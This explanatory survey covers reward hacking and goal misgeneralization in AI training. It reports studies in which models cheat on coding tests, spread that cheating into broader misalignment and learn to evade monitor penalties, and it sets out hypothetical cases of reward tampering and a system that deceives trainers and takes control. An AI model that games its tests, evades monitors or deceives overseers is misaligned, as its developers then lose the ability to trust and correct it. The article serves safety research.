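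Small differences in wording can have a large effect. In a mathematics task where the user was always right during training, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was. In general, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four settings. Developers can therefore choose a prompt without training a model for each candidate, but they still have to know which behaviour to name. Wichers and colleagues also report that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect.

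### Two replications with different results

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment on four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most training settings, but the cheating did not consistently spread to other behaviour. In the four runs they highlight as most misaligned, the misalignment rate averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across the evaluations.

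When the models learned about the cheats from synthetic documents instead, only the two Olmo models learned to use them. Their average misalignment rates were between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one scenario, in which the model could invent a compliance violation by a human colleague. It did so in 15% to 65% of trials, depending on the run. Part of the increase for the smaller Olmo model may be drift that also occurred in training without cheats.

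Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation. In their test on the smaller Olmo model, the highest misalignment rates in two scenarios occurred with inoculation prompts. But they ran this test with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, and they later found that misbehaviour spread more without the penalty, so there may not have been much for the prompts to prevent.

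In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got results much closer to the original. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, and they became more misaligned, unlike the models that never learned to cheat. With inoculation prompts, the models cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never cheated.

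| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Jose and Stastny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Did cheating spread to other behaviour? | Yes | Inconsistently | Yes |
| Effect of inoculation on the spread | 75–90% less | No clear benefit | Close to the level without cheating |

Jose and Stastny also tried training the model, before reinforcement learning began, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed convinced and defended this view even in debates and under hostile prompts. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other cheating models.

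Synthetic documents can influence what a model learns later. When Jose and Stastny wrote documents linking cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat adopted that preference. They conclude that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override an old one, and may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour. This is plausible, but they tested one model and one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might override the old association. For now, a model's stated opinion of cheating seems to be a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

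### When the permission becomes a trigger

An inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when it sees something like the training prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) re-examines seven earlier set-ups with this possibility in mind. If the paper is right, part of inoculation's apparent success comes from removing a cue that the bad behaviour depends on.

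Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts other than the one used in training can also trigger the unwanted behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with harmless prompts. A prompt describing the model as "maximally truth-seeking" led to misaligned answers from the trained model but not from the original. In another experiment, even prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could bring the unwanted behaviour back.

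Models gave fewer misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt when training more closely resembled reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under that prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, compared with 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 3.1% of the time in a version of the experiment that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models trained on their own answers and reasoning, which may help explain why inoculation worked so well in that study. When the researchers instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and trained a model on the edited episodes, misbehaviour still spread, especially to agentic tests.

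Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the inoculation prompt from becoming a trigger in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. In their data, 5% of examples showed only the wanted behaviour, and the rest mixed it with unwanted behaviour. They repeated the clean examples until these made up 25% of training, paired them with a variety of ordinary prompts, and used the inoculation prompt only on the rest. Across six set-ups, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than inoculating everything.

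Mistakenly including mixed examples among the clean ones substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, but mistakenly inoculating some clean examples had little effect on it. The method also did not stop models from misbehaving when a prompt explicitly asked them to.

### One failure or two?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses Denison and colleagues' experiment as its example of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization combined. The rewards for flattery and false checklists were wrong, so learning those behaviours was specification gaming. Editing the reward function added goal misgeneralization, because the model applied what it had learned to a task it had never trained on.

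The paper also describes a hypothetical coding system whose reward depends on how many of its changes a company deploys. The system learns to get changes deployed instead of to write good code. When the company later gives it more permissions, it finds new ways to get changes deployed, which weren't available in training. The reward was wrong from the start, and the new permissions showed how the learned goal generalises.

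*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* puts more weight on generalisation and classes reward tampering as goal misgeneralization. In its account, designers want the system to learn the goals they set, but it learns that it could get more reward by controlling the reward mechanism. The paper compares this to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can simply take the fish once it is a strong adult.

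On this view, the system does not need to have cheated in training. Each time it did what people asked, the computer also stored a high reward value in its memory, so "do what people ask" and "make the stored value high" both fit its training history. The paper argues that a sufficiently capable system that cares about reward would be right to choose the second interpretation, since changing the stored value directly would give it the most reward, and that this generalisation is a mistake only from the designers' point of view.

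If tampering grows out of smaller cheats, correcting the rewards for flattery and checklists should help prevent it, but if it comes from a model understanding how rewards work, it could occur even after training with correct rewards. Denison and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because their models had already earned reward for cheating.

A learned tendency to seek reward and a general habit of gaming evaluations each explain only part of the spread that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed. Wang and colleagues describe how a local shortcut can grow into a more general way of pursuing whatever an evaluator rewards. Their account fits a model that moves from falsifying checklists to editing its reward, since both raise its score. It fits less well when a model that cheated on code tests helps a malicious user in an unrelated conversation, where there may be no score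 to gain. The work on inoculation suggests a change in the model's general character, which seems a better explanation for that case.

That change also doesn't fit the term "goal misgeneralization" well, because the training feedback was wrong and the resulting behaviours don't clearly serve one goal. But in Jose and Stastny's experiments, fixing the exploitable tests prevented both the cheating and its spread, while inoculation prevented only the spread. This supports DeepMind's description of the two as steps in a sequence, even for those who dispute whether to classify failures by their causes.

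## A thought experiment that researchers classify differently

Researchers can disagree about how to classify a failure even when it is hypothetical and no information about the training is withheld. Rohin Shah, who proposed the term "goal misgeneralization", showed this with a quiz about an imaginary coding system.

Programmers describe a feature they want, and the system writes a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program that someone else has to review. If a programmer finds the code useful, they merge it, and the system earns a reward. During training, the programmers always judge correctly.

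In the first version of the story, the system is deployed and builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second version adds that the system had noticed it was being trained and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms. During training, it wrote useful code only to trick people into thinking it was helpful.

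Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each version was "outer" misalignment, "inner" misalignment or ambiguous. Most called the first version outer, and almost all called the second inner. These answers are inconsistent, because the second version only adds information to the first. If the secret plan makes the failure inner, someone who doesn't know whether there was a plan can't be sure the failure is outer.

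### Outer and inner misalignment

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between what the designers want and the objective they use in training. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and what the trained system pursues. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms in 2019 for a narrower case, in which the learned system itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. In that case, the training process is the outer optimiser and the learned system is the inner one.

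*Goal Misgeneralization* drops the assumption that the system carries out such a search. It equates outer misalignment with specification gaming and inner misalignment with goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pairs the terms in nearly the same way, but describes goal misgeneralization only as "related to" inner misalignment.

The two-way split is still standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains misalignment through goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at giving correct answers.

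### Why the answers were inconsistent

Shah's first guess is that people respond to what the description emphasises. The first version describes the training process, which sounds like outer misalignment, and the second describes the system's reasoning, which sounds like inner misalignment. This would explain both answers, but emphasis is a poor basis for classifying failures, because most serious failures involve both a training process that produced the system and a system whose reasoning leads to harm.

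Alternatively, the researchers may have classified deliberate deception as inner and everything else as outer. This explanation fits less well, because the first version doesn't rule out deception and so should have seemed ambiguous to them.

Perhaps they assumed there was no secret plan because the first version didn't mention one, or they thought such a plan unlikely. Someone who gave the plan a 10% chance could consistently call the first version "probably outer" and the second "inner". One commenter said they had reasoned roughly this way. Shah doubts that this was common, because he expects most researchers to find a secret plan fairly likely once they hear about the farms.

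Another possible reason is that the system has a narrow job. A reward for useful code seems complete if the system only writes code, so the farms look like a failure to learn the job properly. But if designers expect a system to act freely in the world, a reward with no penalty for imprisoning people looks badly incomplete.

The quiz measured first reactions in a small group. People changed their minds fairly quickly when they discussed it, and Shah is much less confident that researchers would stay confused if they had time to think.

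### Sorting by objectives

One way to make the terms precise is to use the three objectives described earlier: wishes, blueprint and behaviour. A failure is outer if the blueprint differs from the wishes, and inner if the behaviour differs from the blueprint. So we need to know the coding system's blueprint to classify its failure. The table shows two candidates, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

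| Situation | Reward if the blueprint is "write useful code" | Reward if the blueprint is "get code merged" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training: useful code, which a programmer merges | 1 | 1 |
| Training: useless code, which a programmer rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Farm: useless code, which a captive merges | 0 | 1 |

The failure is inner if the blueprint is "write useful code", because the system departs from it on the farm, and outer if the blueprint is "get code merged", because the system follows it perfectly. The training history can't determine which it is, because both blueprints gave the same rewards throughout training.

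Shah calls this the key problem with sorting by objectives. Such sorting depends on the reward that people *would have* given in situations that never arose in training, and those situations can be imagined in more than one way. The original programmers, safe in their office, would reject the farm's code, but the same code would score highly if the farm's merge buttons were connected to the reward.

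CoinRun doesn't have this problem, because the program that calculates its reward also works on levels with a moved coin.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this ambiguity formally. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. Training may then produce an agent that optimises Ũ in new situations, which is goal misgeneralization. This definition works well when U is known in every situation. In the quiz, either column of the table could be U, and the choice determines whether the same agent is misgeneralizing or doing exactly what its training objective rewards.

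*Goal Misgeneralization* classifies a very similar story as goal misgeneralization. In it, a coding system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge its pull requests. The classification is easier to defend here than in the quiz, because the reward in this story comes from a reward model trained on programmers' comparisons. If the reward model's only input is the code, one could check how it scores the useless code without imagining anyone's working conditions.

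A commenter on the quiz objected that designers can often find out what reward they would have given, by asking the labellers or running the reward function. The commenter argued instead that a reward nobody gave during training had no effect on the trained system, so it can't explain what the system does. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical of sorting by objectives.

Richard Ngo's first framing in *Outer vs inner misalignment* has the same weakness. Under this framing, competent but undesirable behaviour in a new environment is an outer failure if it gets high reward from the original reward function there, and an inner failure if it gets low reward. Ngo acknowledges that the distinction becomes less clear when the new environment is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it. These cases also worry him most,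 since a system that stays competent in such an environment can do more harm.

### Sorting by training feedback

A second method is to look only at the feedback the system actually received. The failure is outer if some of that feedback was bad, and inner if all of it was good but the system behaved badly in new situations. This is close to asking whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, a question that was enough to distinguish the racing boat from the CoinRun agent.

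The method no longer requires guessing what reward a farm would have earned. It is also more closely tied to remedies, since designers can correct bad feedback and respond to bad generalisation with more varied training. Sorting by objectives can suggest a useless repair. If a reward function is wrong only about farms, and no farm appears in training, correcting it produces the same system.

What counts as good feedback is still open, and the quiz shows how much depends on the answer:

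| Good feedback means | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarding good code and not rewarding bad code | Inner | Inner |
| Rewarding good code only if the system wrote it for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |

Under the stricter standard, the second version is an outer alignment failure because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system wrote to deceive them. A similar question about the reasoning behind correct answers came up in the experiment where a model trained on honest answers learned to cheat.

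Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defends the distinction for feedback that depends only on outward behaviour. Such feedback can fail to produce the right motivation by rewarding the system for doing the wrong thing, which he calls an outer failure, or for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, which he calls an inner failure. Punishing the right behaviour is also an outer failure, and punishing bad results that came from good motives is also an inner one. By this standard, both versions of the quiz are inner failures, because training never rewarded the system for doing something the programmers didn't want.

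If a reward already matches the behaviour the designers want, replacing it with another reward for outward behaviour would probably make things worse, so they should change something else, such as the training environment. Byrnes limits his defence, though, because he thinks that training an advanced AI on outward behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the two terms stop being meaningful once feedback also depends on what the system is thinking.

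Shah replied that Byrnes's definition sorts failures by training feedback, using the looser standard, and that adopting the stricter standard could extend it to feedback on thoughts. He objected that real failures are usually a complicated mix. If 3 of 10,000 rewards were wrong and the system later misbehaved, the method doesn't determine whether three mistakes are enough to make the failure outer.

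### Sorting by root cause

Ngo suggests classifying mixed cases by the main cause of the misbehaviour. A failure is outer if the primary cause is incorrect training rewards, and inner if it is inductive biases. He expects more outer failures when the new environment resembles the training environment, and more inner failures when it is very different.

Every reward in the quiz was correct, so the obvious answer is that both versions are inner. Ngo also proposes a more precise test, based on how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour, but the story doesn't give enough information to apply it. A few penalties might have stopped the system from pursuing merges for their own sake, or its inductive biases might have been so strong that almost no change in the rewards would have helped.

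The classification can also change with the available tools. If designers could detect the secret plan inside the network and penalise it, the second version would start to look like a failure to give the right rewards. Ngo considers this an advantage, because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

Shah thinks that asking about root causes is a better intuition than the other two methods but is hard to make precise, because a failure often has no single root cause. Suppose a coding system misbehaves in 40 of 100 tests. Correcting some bad rewards reduces this to 5, and so does making the training tasks more varied without correcting the rewards. Each change prevents 35 of the 40 failures, so at least 30 of them depended on both the bad rewards and the narrow training. Choosing one root cause for those failures would be arbitrary.

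One of Ngo's two further framings divides a system's internal goals into final goals, which it values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it values as a means to something else. Useful code was an instrumental goal in the second version of the quiz, but whether it was one is unspecified in the first version. This framing describes the difference between the versions better than "outer" and "inner" do, but applying it to a real network requires finding the goals inside it. Ngo mainly uses it anyway, because he thinks judging by behaviour puts too much emphasis on failures of existing systems.

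Ngo's last framing concerns systems that keep learning while in use. If a little extra feedback would quickly change a system's goals, the people giving the feedback are largely responsible for a bad outcome. If the goals would barely change, the cause lies earlier. Ngo treats this as a spectrum, with no natural boundary between 10 training steps and 100,000. Feedback also has to arrive in time, because even perfect feedback on the first forced merge would be of little use if the system already controlled the people giving it.

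### Blaming the training set-up

John Wentworth argued for a much broader idea of outer misalignment in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. On his view, a training set-up is outer-aligned only if every system that does well in training would also do well in use. Let π* be a policy that earns the most reward in training:

π* = argmax_π E_train[total reward of π].

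If training produces a harmful policy that is optimal in training, the training objective gives its highest score to something harmful, which is an outer failure. If the harmful policy is not optimal, training failed to find the best one. Inner failures can therefore result only from imperfect optimisation.

Wentworth's main example is evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce in an environment without contraceptive pills. Wanting birth control didn't reduce reproduction there because none was available, but it does now. He calls this an outer failure because success in the old environment was a poor guide to success in the new one. By the same argument, the farm-building system is an outer failure in both versions, assuming that no other system would have earned more reward in training. The CoinRun agent is also an outer failure if running to the end was an optimal way to collect the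 training coins.

Ngo objected that training can never include every situation a system will meet, so this definition would make practically every problem in deployment an outer alignment problem. Wentworth answered that the training environment doesn't have to be identical to the real one, but that the whole set-up, including the system's architecture, has to handle the differences that matter.

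Hubinger said that his own definition of outer alignment covers only the objective. Under it, an objective is outer aligned if optimal systems would be aligned given perfect training and unlimited data, so the choice of training situations is not a factor. But unlimited data about pull requests would presumably include farms, so we would still need to know what reward a farm would earn.

Wentworth later concluded that the others had been using the words differently, and that their definitions were reasonable even if the names were misleading. He restated his argument as

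outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment.

The restated argument is more useful than the original claim because it separates bad generalisation from incomplete training. The coding model that learned to cheat from honest answers seems to have been incompletely trained.

The dispute over what to include in the specification has continued. *A misalignment taxonomy* lists five kinds of inner and two kinds of outer misalignment, and treats them as reasons that can overlap. In one inner kind, the updates to a network push it towards something other than the stated objective. A reader thought this was clearly outer misalignment. Another comment pointed out that, on that reading, any failure to generalise could count as a failure to specify the right training. It recommended comparing the objective with the designers' intention, and the AI with the objective. This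 restores two separate categories, but it again sorts by objectives, so it doesn't settle what the coding system's objective was.

### Turner's case against the decomposition

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner, who later worked on the experiment with honest answers, criticises outer and inner alignment as a plan for building AI. Under this plan, designers first write an objective that captures what they want, then train an AI to care only about that objective. He thinks both steps are unnecessary and may be harder than alignment itself.

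Turner's objection to the first step is that an AI that cares about high scores doesn't care about what the scores are meant to measure. If designers want diamonds and train an AI to seek high evaluations of its diamond-making plans, the AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator. The designers then need an evaluator that even a superintelligent system can't fool. He would rather have an AI that cares about diamonds.

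He compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Reward shapes a network by strengthening the computations that led to it. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The comparison is fair, but the block-stacking robot shows that rewarding an intermediate step can also leave a system stuck at that step.

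This view gives a different answer to the problem of counterfactual rewards. Turner imagines someone who watches an AI through a window and rewards it for reaching gold coins. The AI could in principle replace the window with a screen showing a fake success, which the watcher would also reward. Turner doesn't think this matters if training has produced an AI that cares about gold coins, because it would have no reason to fake success. Similarly, if the coding system had learned to care about useful code, it wouldn't matter what reward a farm would have earned.

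Turner presents the coin example in a dialogue he wrote between himself and an imagined Hubinger. The real Hubinger accepted the dialogue as a reasonable picture of his views. The imagined Hubinger answers that, in practice, designers would need more reward data to rule out other goals, such as silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception. This seems right, so the quality and variety of feedback still matter on Turner's view.

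Turner objects to the second step because people don't simply pursue whatever their brains' reward circuitry responds to. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising his own reward. Turner concludes that human values came from what the usual terminology would call inner alignment failures, so trying to eliminate all such failures excludes the only process known to have produced them. He considers this weak evidence by itself and estimates its strength at about one bit, which would move someone from even odds to two to one.

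He also accepts that rewarding the desired outcome works well for chess, where a program can detect a win. For more open-ended tasks, he says the main difficulty is predicting and controlling how training shapes a system's values, and he doesn't offer a finished method for this.

Byrnes defends the distinction but agrees that designers shouldn't expect to solve outer and inner alignment separately. In the kind of AI he studies, a learned component estimates how much reward each plan will bring. If its estimates became perfectly accurate, it would rate hacking the reward signal very highly. This would count as better inner alignment, since the estimates would match the reward more closely, but it would make the AI more dangerous.

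### Planning instead of labelling

Shah concludes that researchers shouldn't try to label every failure as outer or inner. CoastRunners and CoinRun sort cleanly into specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, but many other cases don't. He finds the distinction more useful for organising a plan:

1. Decide what counts as good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives such feedback on what the AI does.
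3. Look for new situations in which the AI would act badly, and fix the problem by adding them to training or by changing the system's inductive biases.

The coding system's designers would first decide whether to reward useful code that the system wrote to deceive its reviewers. If not, they would need a way to examine its reasoning as well as its code. They would also look for situations where it could pressure reviewers, whether or not any had come up in training.

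Even for planning, Shah would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" because they seem to mislead people. He prefers to talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of training data, and what the AI knows that its overseers don't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, of which he is the first author, has a similar outline, with getting good oversight and working out where the system needs it as separate tasks.

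## Which remedies work on which failure

The cases so far failed for different reasons, so different changes would have prevented them.

| Case | What was wrong | Did the failure need a distribution shift? | What prevented it, or probably would have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray classifier | The hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training sample | Not for learning the cue, but for the drop in accuracy | Equal pneumonia rates at the training hospitals |
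| CoastRunners boat | The score paid for targets, not for finishing | No | A large enough reward for each lap |
| CoinRun agent | The coin always lay at the end of the level | Yes | Moving the coin in some training levels |
| Chatbot that padded its answers | The reward model overrated length | No | Comparisons in which length didn't predict the winner (this helped on one dataset of three) |
| Coding model trained on honest answers | The reasoning in the examples carried a tendency to cheat | No | Training on the answers without the reasoning (untested) |
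| Models whose cheating spread | The tests rewarded cheating | Only for the spread | Tests that can't be cheated, or inoculation prompting for the spread alone |
| Imaginary coding system with "human farms" | Disputed | Yes | Depends on the diagnosis |

The chatbot's padding was specification gaming, but the repair in the table is a change to data, because the fault was in the reward model, which had learned a shortcut.

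### Correcting the feedback

A better reward directly fixes the racing boat's behavior, because it can score racing higher than circling. It does nothing for the CoinRun agent. A rule that subtracted ten points for running past a coin would hardly ever apply in the original training levels, because the coin lies against the end wall and an agent that gets there almost always touches it.

More generally, a reward function influences training only through the rewards it gives there. If two functions R and R′ satisfy

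R(τ) = R′(τ) for every episode τ that occurs in training,

then they produce the same agent, given the same random numbers. It makes no difference that R′ is much better in situations the agent never met.

Even where the old feedback was right, new feedback can help if it adds information. For example, radiologists could outline the inflamed part of each lung instead of only labelling the scan. To reproduce the outlines, a network would need to use the lung area of the scan, since the hospital doesn't determine where the inflammation is. But if the network also had to estimate the probability of pneumonia, it could still adjust that estimate by hospital.

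### Penalising a known loophole

Developers often can't write a better reward because they don't know where the loophole is. They can instead add a monitor that looks for cheating in general and penalises it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a loophole they knew about but had not described to their monitors.

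Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. It earned 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could cheat by writing code that replaced the function that ran the tests. Each set-up had ten training runs, and a run counted as hacking if cheats came to outnumber correct answers or if correct answers fell below half their original rate. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run.

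The researchers tried two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge is another language model that reads its answers. With an ordinary penalty from either one, the model still hacked in most runs. The model trained against the standard judge solved 12.7% of test problems, barely more than the roughly 12% it solved before training. Using a more capable judge raised this to 19.4%, although the two judges had been about equally accurate in tests before training.

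In an earlier and shorter trial of the same loophole, a probe penalty stopped the hacking in all three runs, but that probe was trained on examples of this kind of cheat. Wong and colleagues also suppressed hacking with a probe trained on cheats from earlier runs. A developer can train such a probe only after finding the cheat, and by then it is usually simpler to run the tests where the model's code can't reach them.

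The effect of a penalty depends partly on simple arithmetic. Let a be the monitor's accuracy and p the model's chance of solving a problem honestly, and suppose a flagged answer loses 3 points. The expected rewards are

cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 3a,

honest work: 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a).

The last term is the penalty from false alarms. With a 90% accurate monitor and a model that solves 35% of problems, cheating earns a reward of 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25. Wong and colleagues give the same figures. Honest work earns more reward whenever p > 2(1 − a), so the model must solve more than 20% of problems if the monitor is 90% accurate, and more than 40% if it is 80% accurate.

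This assumes that accuracy stays constant, but with real monitors it didn't. The researchers also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these worked at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, unlike random errors, and the model learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed. If the monitor in the example came to catch only 60% of cheats, with the same rate of false alarms, cheating would earn 1.7 and honest work would still earn 1.25.

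Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking a safety rule earns more reward than following it, even after penalties, training favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle. More training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at avoiding detection. Baum's argument is an analysis of incentives, but the results with real monitors fit it well.

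A heavier penalty isn't a reliable remedy. Light penalties didn't stop the hacking, and heavier ones stopped more of it but put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's or judge's score, the model in 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers, in a form that kept the monitor's score low. Discarding flagged answers kept the model from changing its internal activations to mislead probes, but it still learned cheats that the probe had misjudged from the start.

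Easier problems reduced hacking. When the model could initially solve 49% of the problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and they started about 70 steps later on average. The reward function still favored cheating, which earned 3.5 points every time, while honest work earned about 2 on average. A likely explanation is that training scored each answer relative to a group of 16 answers to the same problem. If the other 15 are wrong, a single cheat stands out, but if half are correct, training reinforces those just as strongly. The model may therefore become good at honest solutions before it finds the loophole. Doubling the length of training made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it.

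Wong and colleagues combined several of these improvements in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An improved judge reduced this agreement by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw, without reducing performance. In a biography task that rewarded detail too much, an improved judge cut the rate of invented facts by about 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. The researchers still don't consider monitoring a substitute for designing the environment carefully.

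A monitor of this kind would not have helped with CoinRun, because even a perfect detector of agents that ignore coins would have found almost nothing in the original training levels.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

Researchers often study shortcuts with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses as its running example. The task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a network can do well by using the background. A network that does this fails on a landbird photographed by a lake.

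Group-robust training divides the data by label and cue, which gives four groups here, such as landbirds in front of water. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Group-robust training minimises the error in whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g error_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and g for a group.

In the invented example from earlier, the four groups are the patients with and without pneumonia at each of the two hospitals. The first hospital had 800 patients with pneumonia and 200 without, and the second had 50 with and 950 without.

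| Rule | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Average if all four groups count equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go by the hospital | 87.5% | 0% | 50% |
| Read the lungs at the first hospital, call everyone at the second healthy | 90% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Read the lungs everywhere | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Ordinary training selects the second rule, which misses every sick patient at the second hospital. Group-robust training selects the third. The much simpler method in the last column, which gives each group the same total weight, also selects the third. A developer who knows the groups should probably try equal weighting first, and use group-robust training only if it does better.

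Both methods need someone to identify the cue and label it in the training data. They can also fail when a very large network memorises the training examples that its shortcut gets wrong. Suppose the network uses the hospital as a shortcut but has memorised the healthy patients at the first hospital and the sick ones at the second. Its training error is then zero in every group, so neither method has any error to correct, even though the network would fail on new patients like the ones it memorised.

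Invariant training favors features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sources of data. Suppose that in one collection of photographs 90% of the birds in front of water are waterbirds, and in another only 60% are. If 95% of birds with webbed feet are waterbirds in both collections, the method should use the feet and ignore the background. The misleading correlation has to vary between collections, but the individual pictures don't need background labels.

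In the hospital example, a strict search for constant relations could reject the feature that doctors want, the lung reading, because its relation to the diagnosis differs between hospitals. If lungs are read with 85% accuracy, a positive reading means a 96% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital, where most patients are sick, but only a 23% chance at the second. A rule that recognises the hospital and applies its usual pneumonia rate would pass the test, because that rate is consistent within each hospital's data.

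Neither method fixes the boat-racing failure, because giving a track more or less weight doesn't change which behaviour scores higher on it. For CoinRun, the groups would be levels with the coin at the end and levels with the coin elsewhere. Giving the second group more weight could help, but only if training includes some of those levels and someone has noticed that they differ.

### Choosing levels by regret

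Regret-based training can find the important levels without anyone labelling them. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets:

regret(π, ℓ) = max_π′ V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ),

where V(π, ℓ) is the total reward that policy π can expect on level ℓ. Ordinary training samples levels from a fixed mixture. In the regret-based version, a second procedure, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

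If few training levels have a moved coin, an agent that always runs to the end loses so little reward on average that ordinary training may never correct it. But on a level with a moved coin, its regret can be as high as the coin's full value, so the adversary should keep picking such levels until the agent goes for the coin. Picking levels where the agent earns little reward would work less well, because some of those levels are impossible for any agent.

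*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training to minimize worst-case regret works against goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level and so has zero regret. If training brings the agent's regret on its worst level within ε of that policy's, its regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it might meet later. Ordinary training has no such guarantee because it controls only average regret.

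The experiments used three grid worlds with a mouse. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and in the third the mouse collected keys to open chests. The simplest adversary stored high-regret levels and replayed them. A more advanced one, called ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels.

In the first world, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When given exact regret values, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. With no such levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them.

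Exact regret is rarely available, because it requires knowing the best possible score on each level. In practice, the estimate uses the best score seen on the level so far. In the world with keys and chests, training levels usually had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The levels that could correct this habit had few chests, and the agent seldom got a high score on them by luck. The estimated regret on those levels was therefore too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

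Another weakness appears when some regret is unavoidable. If a coin lies behind one of two identical doors, even the best agent will sometimes pick the wrong one. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that an adversary can get stuck on levels like this, where the agent has nothing more to learn, even though the agent could still improve on other levels. With the paper's revised method, the agent keeps learning in these cases.

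Regret-based training could make specification gaming worse. In the invented boat example, racing earns 100 points a minute and circling in a lagoon earns 120. A boat that races has a regret of 20 points a minute on a track with a lagoon and none on a track without one. The adversary would keep choosing tracks with lagoons until the boat learned to circle, so the method needs a reward that is reliable on unusual levels.

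### Asking when the learned rules disagree

When designers can't create the situations that would separate the intended rule from the others, they can have the system keep several rules and require a person's input when the rules give different answers. A simple way to do this is to train an ensemble of models on the same task from different random starting points and let the system act by itself only when the models agree.

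The flight-booking assistant could do this by asking Alice whenever its two sets of weights chose different flights. Her answer would also rule out one set of weights, so later bookings would need fewer questions.

Training five models takes about five times as much computing as training one, and someone has to answer a question each time the models disagree. If they disagree on 3% of 10,000 decisions a day, that is 300 questions a day, and most may concern harmless differences. Raising the threshold for asking saves time but lets more mistakes through. Some systems, such as a car that must brake at once, can't wait for an answer.

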